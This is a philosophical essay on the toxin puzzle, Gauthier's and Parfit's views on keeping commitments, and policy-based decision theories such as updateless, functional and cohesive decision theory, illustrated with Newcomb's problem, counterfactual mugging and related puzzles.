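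Kavka says in an aside that promising himself to drink the toxin could help the man win if he were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, whatever the circumstances, but he isn't. Pride gives such people an incentive to drink, because they would lose something they value if they didn't. The billionaire's terms seem to allow this incentive because these people already have the pride and don't need to arrange anything.

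Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, asks whether a promise to oneself could oblige anyone else to drink. He denies that it creates a moral obligation in this case. The man made the promise only to get rich, nobody suffers if he breaks it, and whatever motives his past self had are now satisfied. At most, the man has a practical obligation to look after his own interests, which counts against drinking because his interests now favour staying well.

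Someone who thinks that self-promises bind until release could answer that Levy confuses the purpose of a promise with what it requires. A promise to repay a loan still binds after the borrower has spent the money. But the lender can refuse to release the borrower, whereas the man in the toxin puzzle can release himself.

### Judging a way of deliberating

David Gauthier thinks the man can win and should drink. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) starts from a version of Hume's two farmers. The farmer whose crops ripen first is indifferent to her neighbour, and she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she needn't worry about her reputation. She is a poor liar, and her neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. He will help her only if she sincerely assures him that she will return the favour.

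If she always does whatever will make her life go best from then on, she knows she won't return his help. She therefore can't sincerely assure him that she will, and they both harvest alone.

Gauthier is troubled by the reply that the farmer has still done the best a rational person can do. Her reasons are supposed to come from her aim that her life go as well as possible, yet acting on them makes it go worse. He therefore judges ways of deliberating rather than individual acts. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. If the farmer deliberates in a way that would lead her to return the favour, she can sincerely assure her neighbour that she will, and so get help with her harvest.

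Gauthier argues that an agent should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves her better off than she would have been had she never made it. He also allows reasonable changes of mind, for instance when circumstances turn out significantly different from what she expected.

| Commitment | If the agent keeps it | If the agent breaks it | If the agent had never made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning help at harvest | gets help and gives it | gets help for nothing | harvests alone |
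| Drinking the toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million | no money, no illness |

The test compares keeping the commitment with never having made it. Returning help is better for the farmer than harvesting alone, and getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better for the man than getting neither, so the farmer should return the help and the man should drink the toxin. Breaking the commitment would be better still in both cases. But Gauthier argues that nobody can plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it, even though a person may in fact give one and later break it.

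Gauthier also tries to make drinking seem less absurd. He imagines that the billionaire would accept an arrangement in which the man spends the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. Enduring this for a million dollars would surely be rational, Gauthier argues, so it must be better simply to decide to drink and have a comfortable night.

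That shows that being able to make up one's mind would be valuable. But the straps work by preventing the man on the couch from doing anything else, so he has no choice to make when the lock opens. The man who slept comfortably does have a choice, and the couch example doesn't explain why he should choose to drink. Gauthier replies that anyone who won't drink has to outwit his own rationality to get the money. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

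### When a threat fails

Threats seem very similar to assurances, since both can influence someone only if the speaker sincerely intends to follow through. In Gauthier's example of a threat, a lane connects the same two farmers to the public road, and the neighbour lives further along it. They have maintained the shared stretch together, but the other farmer now plans to stop because he thinks she will need to maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops. He would lose more from a ruined lane than he would save by not working on it, but she would rather maintain it alone than lose it.

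Suppose she makes the threat sincerely and he defies it. If she carries it out, neither of them has a usable lane. If she had never made it, he would have stopped working and she would have maintained the lane by herself, which she prefers to having no usable lane. Carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than never having made it, so it fails the test. If she understands this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

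The farmer has to honour her assurance only if it worked, and by then she has her neighbour's help, whereas she has to carry out her threat only if it failed, when she has gained nothing from it to offset the loss from carrying it out.

Gauthier had previously defended a more demanding rule, on which an agent should carry out a commitment if it was rational to make it, given what she knew then. On that rule, a government that reasonably threatened nuclear retaliation would have to retaliate if deterrence failed. He gave up the rule because when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it wasn't her best course, though she had believed it was. If she carried it out, she would be disregarding that knowledge. When an assurance succeeds, she learns no such thing, because everything has gone as she hoped.

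MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, doubts that the newer rule is an improvement. Someone who can't make threats avoids a small risk of having to carry out a terrible one, but she may also have to accept an attack that a threat would almost certainly have prevented. MacIntosh also sees no difference in principle between giving up an advantage to honour an assurance and giving up a larger one to carry out a threat. The person who honours an assurance can say that making it left her better off overall, but he asks why that should settle what is rational.

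### A promise that depends on luck

The newer rule also excludes some assurances that most people would want to be able to give. In Gauthier's example, chance determines whether the farmer gains from exchanging help. The first number in the diagram measures how well the neighbour's life goes, and the second measures how well the farmer's life goes.

```
neighbour         chance                  farmer

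[ ]--- help ---> ( )--- good (0.8) ---> [ ]--- help ----> 10, 8
 |                |                      +---- don't ---> 0, 10
 |                |
 |                +---- bad (0.2) ----> [ ]--- help ----> 10, 0
 |                                       +---- don't ---> 0, 10
 |
 +--- don't help ---------------------------------------> 9, 5
```

If she always returns his help, she can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, compared with 5 if they work alone, so giving him an unconditional assurance looks worthwhile. But if her luck is bad, keeping the assurance leaves her with 0, and she would have had 5 if she had never given it. Under the test, she should not help in that case. The only promise she can sincerely make is to help if her luck is good. Her neighbour can then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from helping her and 9 from staying at home, so he refuses.

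Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies. If the farmer has a policy of giving such assurances and honouring them whatever her luck, she should ask when her luck is bad whether she is worse off than if she had never adopted the policy, not whether this one assurance left her worse off.

Suppose she expects to face this gamble ten times, with neighbours who all help her. Without the policy she would get 5 each time, or 50 in total. If her luck is bad the first time, honouring the assurance gives her 0, but she can still expect 9 × 6.4 = 57.6 from the rest. That is more than 50, so she helps. If she expected only four gambles, the policy would give her 3 × 6.4 = 19.2 after bad luck the first time, less than the 20 she would get without it, so she wouldn't help.

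Her past luck matters too. If six of the first nine gambles went well and the last goes badly, keeping her assurance would leave her with 48. She would have had 50 without the policy, so she breaks it. If seven had gone well, she would have 56 and would keep her assurance. A tenth neighbour who knows that only six went well will stay at home. It seems strange that whether the policy binds her on the last occasion should depend on how lucky she has been.

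A policy can also make it rational to carry out a costly threat that would otherwise be ruled out. Gauthier imagines a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose the policy has gained the firm 30 by discouraging price cuts, and retaliating now would cost 12. The firm would still be 18 better off than it would have been without the policy, so the directors should retaliate, even if doing so will deter nobody in future. If retaliating would cost 40, the firm would end up 10 worse off than without the policy, so they shouldn't.

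Gauthier uses this limit to exclude what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. No policy could have gained her enough to make up for the disaster, so she can't sincerely make such a threat. He adds that threats might be useless in a world of fully rational people, who could adopt policies of resisting them.

Whether a commitment is rational on Gauthier's view depends on how broadly the agent defines her policy. The threat about the lane fails when judged by itself but may pass if the farmer groups it with twenty others, most of which worked. Gauthier needs some principle for deciding which commitments belong together. Otherwise, an agent could justify almost any act that leaves her moderately worse off by including it in a successful policy.

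### Parfit on rational irrationality

Derek Parfit agrees that people can benefit from becoming someone who keeps commitments, but he denies that this makes keeping them rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he returns to the man who takes a drug so that a robber's threats won't work on him. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier had replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing. It still results from a state of mind that it is rational for the man to be in, but it is hard to accept that this makes the act rational.

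The test for commitments doesn't apply to this example, because the man never committed himself to burning anything. But the example may still be a problem for the principle behind the test. If a way of deliberating is rational whenever using it best serves one's aim, then the man's crazy way of deliberating seems rational for that hour.

Parfit's other main example does affect the test. Two people live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The second protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

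On Gauthier's older rule, the threat-ignorer should refuse and die, since becoming a threat-ignorer was a reasonable choice. On the newer one, he may hand over the coconut, because ignoring this threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made the commitment. Parfit then adds that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Even if he refuses and dies now, he will have lived longer than he would have without the commitment, so the newer rule seems to require him to refuse.

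Gauthier could reply that the rescue party is an unexpected change that justifies reconsidering. But he had allowed that a person might have the best prospects only with an unqualified disposition to ignore threats, and a disposition with exceptions for emergencies is qualified. Parfit argues that a past benefit, even a very large one, gives the man no reason to throw his life away for a coconut. I find this convincing, and it is awkward for Gauthier, because the man with the toxin also has only a past benefit to cite as a reason to drink it.

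Parfit considers a weaker rule, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still makes one's life go better. Under this rule, it is no longer rational for the threat-ignorer to ignore threats once that disposition stops being beneficial. But the rule also allows the farmer to break her word once her crops are in, provided she has no new agreement to negotiate, so Gauthier can't use it to defend keeping assurances.

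Gauthier thinks Parfit's account makes rational deliberation self-defeating, since a rational person has to make herself irrational to achieve her aim. He finds no formal inconsistency in this, but he thinks it is a mistake to accept a self-defeating account when there is one that isn't. He admits that his own account doesn't completely avoid the problem, because a sincere apocalyptic threat might save someone from a serious misfortune, but her rationality would prevent her from making it.

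Parfit doesn't think the problem needs solving. A demon might reward people for reasoning badly, which would make bad reasoning useful but not good. He makes the same point about beliefs. If the man would be paid for believing that drinking the toxin is rational, he has a practical reason to get himself to believe it, but the payment isn't evidence that the belief is true. Gauthier accepts the point about demons. His defence has to be that acts, unlike beliefs, have no standard of correctness apart from the ways of deliberating that serve the agent's aim. Someone who already thinks it obvious that the man shouldn't drink will take its obviousness as a reason to reject the defence.

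### What to compare drinking with

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, also argues against drinking, because it fails his no-regret condition. A man who drinks will spend the next day ill, with money he would have had anyway, and he won't be glad he went through with it. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman finds resolution too rigid but thinks sophistication can't account for cases where people should keep a plan they now rank lower. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare a strongly resolute person to a machine locked into its plan.

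An agent who follows Gauthier's view and drinks the toxin can say he is glad of the whole plan, including the illness, because it made him a millionaire. Bratman asks him to compare drinking with not drinking, whereas Gauthier asks him to compare drinking with never having intended to drink. They disagree largely about which comparison matters, and each can call the other's irrelevant.

Gauthier calls the course of intending and then drinking rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. Levy argues that the same standard requires comparing drinking with not drinking, and that this comparison makes drinking irrational. A rational course of action may contain an irrational part. Gauthier would answer that he applies the standard to ways of deliberating and never to single acts. Levy replies that this is the claim in dispute, and that the benefits of accepting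 it don't show that it is true. As in McClennen's urn case, the argument for following through appeals to what would have happened without the plan, which the agent can no longer bring about.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* also discusses why ordinary people can't win the prize, and names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters.

### Preferring to drink

Gauthier's test also faces what MacIntosh calls the reversion problem. Before her neighbour has helped, the farmer does best with a way of deliberating that would lead her to help him back, but once he has helped, she does best with one that wouldn't. If she should always use the way of deliberating that serves her aim, she should switch as soon as her crops are harvested. Her neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help, just as he wouldn't on the theory that Gauthier rejects.

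Gauthier once suggested to MacIntosh that an agent whose commitments lapse in this way doesn't deliberate in the most advantageous way, because everyone can see that her commitments are empty. MacIntosh agrees. He thinks the trouble is that her aim stays the same but supports different intentions before and after the neighbour helps.

A commitment might last if the agent could no longer undo it. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) considers treating a disposition as a kind of doomsday machine in a person's head, which will produce the act whatever she prefers when the time comes. Such a disposition would bind her, and it could well be worth having. But Gauthier wants her to choose the act freely and rationally when it is due, and she would not be choosing it if the machine produced it.

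MacIntosh proposes that the agent revise her preferences instead. Suppose a leader wants as little harm as possible and can deter an attack only by sincerely threatening to retaliate. She should come to want as little harm as possible except where she has had to threaten it. This change serves her original aim by making an attack less likely. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating serves her new preferences. She also has no reason to change back, since doing so would be a loss by those preferences.

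In the toxin case, the proposal is that before midnight the man should come to care more about keeping his commitment to drink than about avoiding a day's illness. He would then have a reason to drink, and so could intend to. He would in effect become one of the strange people in Kavka's aside. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person's desires would change automatically when changing them served her existing ones, much as her beliefs change with new evidence.

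It is hard to see why his preferences would change. The man in Kavka's puzzle can't form an intention just because having it would pay, and most people can't form a desire that way either. Even if he could form the desire, he would drink the toxin because he now wanted to keep his commitment more than he wanted to stay well. The proposal solves the reversion problem by changing what he wants, so it no longer explains how his decision could bind him while his preferences stay the same.

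### After the money arrives

Suppose the man manages to intend to drink, perhaps because Gauthier has persuaded him. The scanner detects the intention, and by morning he has the money. In the afternoon he looks at the vial and says that the commitment has already served its purpose. He is calm, his preferences haven't changed since midnight, and he has learned nothing unexpected, so he isn't giving in to temptation.

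Gauthier can tell the man that even if he drinks, he will be better off than if he had never committed himself. The man can agree, but reply that he will be better off still if he doesn't drink. Gauthier can add that someone who had planned to reason this way couldn't have won the money. The man can agree again, since he had no such plan. He won the money because he sincerely intended to drink, and he now thinks he was wrong about what he would have reason to do.

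A man who wins the billionaire's money by intending to drink the toxin, and then doesn't drink it, may not be able to form that intention again. If the billionaire repeats the offer next week, the man will remember that he didn't drink, and he will find it hard to believe at midnight that he is going to. That gives him an incentive to drink today if he expects another offer. If he doesn't expect one, he has to decide whether his earlier intention is reason enough to make himself ill for a day when he already has the money.

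## Decision theories that choose policies instead of acts

The man with the vial compares drinking the toxin with leaving it alone, and the comparison is easy because he already has the money. McClennen and Gauthier want him to give weight to the plan he made at midnight. Some more recent decision theorists think he should instead work out which policy would have been best before any of this began, and follow it whether or not he ever adopted it. These theorists developed the idea mainly for agents whose choices somebody else can predict.

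### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A man who predicts such choices correctly 99 per cent of the time has already made his prediction and left. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

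An evidential decision theorist judges an act by how good it would be to learn that she was going to do it. If the woman learns that she will take only box B, she can be 99 per cent sure that it is full, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B.

A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it would cause, and nothing the woman does now can change what is in box B. If she thinks it is full with probability p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both, and since the predictor nearly always foresees this, she usually finds box B empty.

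Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, covers both theories with one formula for the expected utility of an act a:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over every way w the world might be, and u(w) is the value the agent places on w. For an evidential decision theorist, cr(w : a) is her credence in w given that she does a. For a causal decision theorist, it is roughly her credence that w would come about if she did a.

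Evidential decision theorists like to point out that they leave with more money, but *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a well-known case in which evidential reasoning does worse. In the imagined case, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up something she would have enjoyed without improving her health.

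The two kinds of theorist disagree about what an act is worth, but both evaluate single acts, using the agent's beliefs at the time of acting.

### From acts to functions

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed that an agent should think of itself as an algorithm, and consider what would follow if that algorithm returned one output instead of another. The later version of his updateless decision theory, which McAllister (2011) sets out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, works like this:

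1. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every function f from possible inputs to outputs.
2. It calculates EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), where E is a possible history, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is how likely the agent takes E to be if it implements f.
3. It finds the function f* with the highest total.
4. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X).

Dai first had the agent choose its output for each input separately. An example on the forum LessWrong, where much of this work appeared, shows why he changed this. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

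| | Takes $10 on tails | Takes $20 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes $10 on heads** | $10 | $0 |
| **Takes $20 on heads** | $0 | $20 |

An agent that sees heads and believes it would have taken $10 on tails does best to take $10. If it instead compares all four functions from coin result to choice, it takes $20 on both heads and tails.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, because f* can assign different outputs to different inputs. In Dai's example, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best function bases each prediction on the balls that remain, so the agent makes the same predictions as it would if it revised its beliefs after every draw.

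In fact, choosing a policy in advance often makes no difference. Suppose that what happens after each observation o depends only on what the agent does then. If P(o) is the probability of o and V(o, a) is the value it can expect from doing a after seeing o, then

EU(π) = Σ P(o) · V(o, π(o)).

Each term in a policy's expected utility contains only one act, so the agent finds the best policy by picking the best act for each observation, as it would if it were choosing acts directly. Choosing policies and choosing acts can give different results when something else, such as a predictor, responds to what the agent would do.

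### The hitchhiker

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* presents a version of a case from Parfit. A man with no money on him is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who can predict his behavior almost perfectly will take him to the city only if the driver predicts that the man will pay him $1,000 on arrival. In Schmied's version, the man has reached the city and is standing in front of a cash machine, and the driver can't make him pay.

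A causal decision theorist keeps his money because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist also keeps his money, because he already knows he is safe and refusing to pay would not be evidence that he is going to die. A driver who is good at predicting people foresees this and leaves either of them in the desert.

Suppose the man values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99 per cent of the time. The policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If the driver is right only 51 per cent of the time, paying is still better, at $509,490 compared with $490,000.

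Gauthier also thinks the man should pay if he sincerely promised to, because even after losing the $1,000 he is better off than if he had made no promise and been left behind. But the driver relies on a prediction, so the man may not have promised anything.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which paying does not benefit the payer. Omega, an honest and extremely good predictor, tells a woman that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again.

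| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once an agent knows that the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An updateless agent still pays because it keeps using the probabilities from before the toss.

Gauthier's test doesn't support paying here. The hitchhiker could say that his policy saved his life, but this woman's policy has gained her nothing and is about to cost her $100. She also couldn't have signed a contract in advance, because she first hears of the deal after the coin has landed.

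Other agents would sometimes have agreed to pay if someone had asked them earlier. LessWrong's account of their answers assumes that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation:

| When someone asks for a commitment | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| After the scan, before the agent sees the coin | refuses | agrees | agrees |
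| After the agent sees tails | refuses | refuses | agrees |

The causal agent stops agreeing to pay once the scan is done, because its decision can no longer affect the simulation. The evidential agent still treats its decision as evidence of what the simulation does, and stops agreeing only when it learns that it can no longer get the $10,000. Either agent might pay even then if it thought it could be the simulation.

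People's intuitions about the case differ. One reader of Nesov's post offered a more ordinary version. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your door with the last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another reader pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after. Bob also spent money on you, whereas Omega has spent nothing.

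### Eve and the apple

A causal decision theorist can say that the hitchhiker's problem is his inability to bind himself. If he could have signed an enforceable contract in the desert, he would have done so and lived. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) give a similar defence for a stranger case.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10. Taking one more piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with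 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones. Planning to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because once she reached that point she would have good reason to take one more. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece, who all have her interests at heart but can't coordinate. In their view, such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

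Meacham turns this into a Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Binding here means having an extra act available that leads directly to the outcome of a chosen course of action. This is different from willpower, since an agent with an iron will who always planned and acted as standard decision theory prescribes would do no better than an agent without one.

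Meacham shows that the principle helps evidential decision theory, which Arntzenius and his co-authors reject. Evidential decision theorists had boasted that they end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and Arntzenius had answered with a case where they end up poorer. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

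An evidential decision theorist who hears that she will win would rather win $2 than $1. If she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, and over ten games she can expect to lose $7. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before hearing the prediction would commit to betting on the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against her theory. The principle doesn't excuse the causal decision theorist's losses in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made his prediction before she was born, because no commitment of hers could affect the prediction.

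Meacham's main objection is that saying Eve would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to saying she would be fine in a different situation. Being omniscient would help her too, but nobody thinks this excuses a decision theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't. Eve's inability to bind herself would be a good excuse if no rule could keep her in Eden without binding, so Meacham constructs a rule that can.

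### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham calls his rule cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, CS, is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts available. The value of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w),

where ic stands for her initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. The colon can have either its evidential or its causal reading. The agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy with the highest value. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to.

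For Eve, taking a million pieces and stopping is worth almost 1, and taking them all is worth −9, so she may stop. This is a good answer to the Binding Principle as Meacham states it, because it shows that agents who can't bind themselves need not end up like Eve, but it doesn't yet show that a rational agent would follow the rule.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causal view against a related argument from Arif Ahmed. Ahmed adds a second stage to Newcomb's problem. Box A is now empty, and box B holds $100 if the predictor expected the woman to take only box B. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether he was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that he was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that he was wrong.

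| Her two choices | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes B, bets he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes B, bets he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both, bets he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both, bets he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever he expected, the fourth row is $50 better than the first, and the second is $50 better than the third. So a causal decision theorist choosing a whole plan would never bet that he was right. But when the time comes to bet, she is almost certain that he was right, so she bets that he was.

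Schwarz thinks the agent makes no mistake, because she never controls both choices at once and should treat her later choice like another person's. Choosing a whole plan would take a kind of control she doesn't have, so the fact that some plan would have paid more is irrelevant to what she should do now.

This is reasonable to say about Eve, whose present choice doesn't influence her later ones. The hitchhiker makes only one choice, so for him the question is whether the driver's prediction depends in any relevant sense on what he does at the cash machine. Cohesive decision theory doesn't settle this, since it has both an evidential and a causal version.

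### What a prediction depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the prediction does depend on the agent's choice, and they call the relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent computes the same function as the agent. An agent who follows their functional decision theory therefore considers what would happen if that function had a different output, both in her own head and in the predictor's model, and she takes only box B. In the lesion case she smokes, because an artery doesn't compute anything about her decisions.

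They support this distinction by observing that the two cases differ even by a causal decision theorist's standards. Suppose someone offers her two binding commitments early enough to matter, one to take only box B and one never to smoke. She accepts the first because it makes the million much more likely, and turns down the second because it would do nothing to prevent cancer.

The difficulty is working out what would follow if a function had a different output, which is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Dai's proposal faces the same difficulty because his agent reasons about the logical consequences of its output. He assumed the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and called the underlying problem open.

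Other theorists try to get similar results from causation alone. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Wolfgang Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist should take only box B once she counts her own state of mind as a cause of both her choice and the prediction. Barnett's student thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based causal decision theory that draws on Judea Pearl's causal graphs. In these graphs, a causal decision theorist works out an act's effects by setting the act's variable to a chosen value and tracing what follows. In outline, an agent using the policy-based theory sets the variable for her policy instead. Predictors and simulations respond to her policy, so their behaviour changes with it.

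This avoids impossible arithmetic, but it raises the question of when a policy exists. A policy must be in place before a prediction to affect it, but the woman in front of the boxes starts deliberating afterwards. If her policy is a fact about how she already was, it is hard to see how she can choose it now.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | Beliefs it uses | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
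| Cohesive (Meacham) | a strategy | initial | evidential or causal |
| Updateless (Dai) | a function from inputs to outputs | prior | logical |
| Functional (Yudkowsky and Soares) | the output of its decision function | usually prior | subjunctive |
| Reflexive causal (Spohn) | an act | current | causal, through its state of mind |
| Policy-based causal (Barnett) | a policy | prior | causal, through its policy |

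The entry "usually prior" reflects a disagreement over what "functional decision theory" means. Schmied uses it as an umbrella term for updateless approaches, but notes that many people have in mind a narrower version, which handles some forms of counterfactual mugging less well. He also separates two easily confused questions: how an agent should work out what would follow from a choice, which is where he places Spohn's theory, and whether the agent should keep using its earlier beliefs.

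The separation explains why choosing policies doesn't by itself settle Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who chooses a policy for her whole life will still take both boxes if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. An ordinary evidential decision theorist leaves box A behind without being updateless.

### A policy nobody adopted

Resolute choosers and updateless agents both violate separability, because they sometimes turn down what looks best at the time on the basis of how things looked earlier. But a resolute chooser acts on a plan she has made. Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory requires no plan, willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The woman who meets Omega has never heard of the deal, so she has made no plan for it. If resoluteness means keeping to plans one has actually made, a resolute chooser in her place keeps the $100, while an updateless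 agent pays.

The theories also deal with different conflicts. McClennen's woman at the urn changes her ranking because her preferences violate expected utility theory. Dai, Meacham, and Yudkowsky and Soares all assume that agents maximise expected utility, so on their theories she has no good reason to have those preferences.

Like Piper's version of resolute choice, these theories escape Hobbes's objection but give the runner's decision on Sunday no role. The best policy may well not include running in the rain. Nobody is predicting what she will do in the rain and rewarding her for it on dry days, so the best policy for wet mornings is to do whatever is best on those mornings. Her later self may draw conclusions from what she does today, as Ainslie thinks, but a causal decision theorist would take that into account too.

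Eve's case leaves more room for a decision. However many pieces she takes, one more would be better, so she has no best strategy. Meacham lets her follow any strategy that comes close enough to the limit. But whichever piece Satan offers next, some acceptable strategy has her take it and stop later, so cohesive decision theory permits her to stop at many points and never requires her to. If Eve resolves to take exactly a million pieces and is resolute, she has to stop there. Her decision matters because it selects one policy from many that are almost equally good.

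An agent who judges strategies as if she were sure to follow them can also do badly. In another of Meacham's examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Meacham accepts that the theory's recommendation is counterintuitive.

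Schmied proposes keeping the policies without calling every act they prescribe rational. People would use decision theory to determine which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" to determine what to commit themselves to, including some irrational acts. This is close to Parfit's view of the man who takes the drug. One reader of Schmied's post objected that Schmied concedes the most important point, which is whether paying is rational.

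### Which earlier beliefs

Suppose the woman hears on Monday that Omega will toss a coin, and on Tuesday that it landed tails. On Wednesday, Omega explains the deal and asks for $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 by her beliefs on Monday and −$100 by her beliefs on Tuesday. An updateless agent uses the earlier beliefs, but then it needs a reason to use Monday's rather than even earlier ones. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises a similar question about where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from, since she may never have thought about the coin until Omega told her how it had landed.

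Meacham considers three accounts of an agent's initial credences. They might be the first credences she ever had, but he finds this arbitrary. They might be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, which is the account he prefers. Or they might be the credences of an ideal person in her situation.

The choice can change what she should do. In the comments on Nesov's post, a reader invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the woman opens a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is less than about 0.33.

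Suppose that p was 0.4 and Omega emerges. The woman knows that she won't meet No-mega, but if she judges her policy by the beliefs she had before opening the box, she should refuse. Other readers replied that anyone facing Omega should give much more weight to Omega. That would be sensible advice for someone who revises her beliefs, but an updateless agent is not supposed to revise hers when judging her policy. And if her initial credences are the ones she should have with no evidence, she has to decide how likely No-mega was before she knew anything about the world.

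Some people simply insist that Eve should act on what she believes now. Meacham replies that if they mean that a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility by current credences, they have assumed the theory in dispute. He thinks that we should judge a decision theory by whether its verdicts seem right. This standard supports him in Eve's case, since almost everyone thinks that she should stay in Eden. It supports him much less in the Omega case, because people disagree about whether to pay.

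His formula also uses the agent's initial utilities, which matters when her preferences change. Verbeek's boy of eleven, who finds girls repulsive, would have to go on avoiding them at sixteen because of what he wanted as a child. Meacham has a second version that avoids this:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

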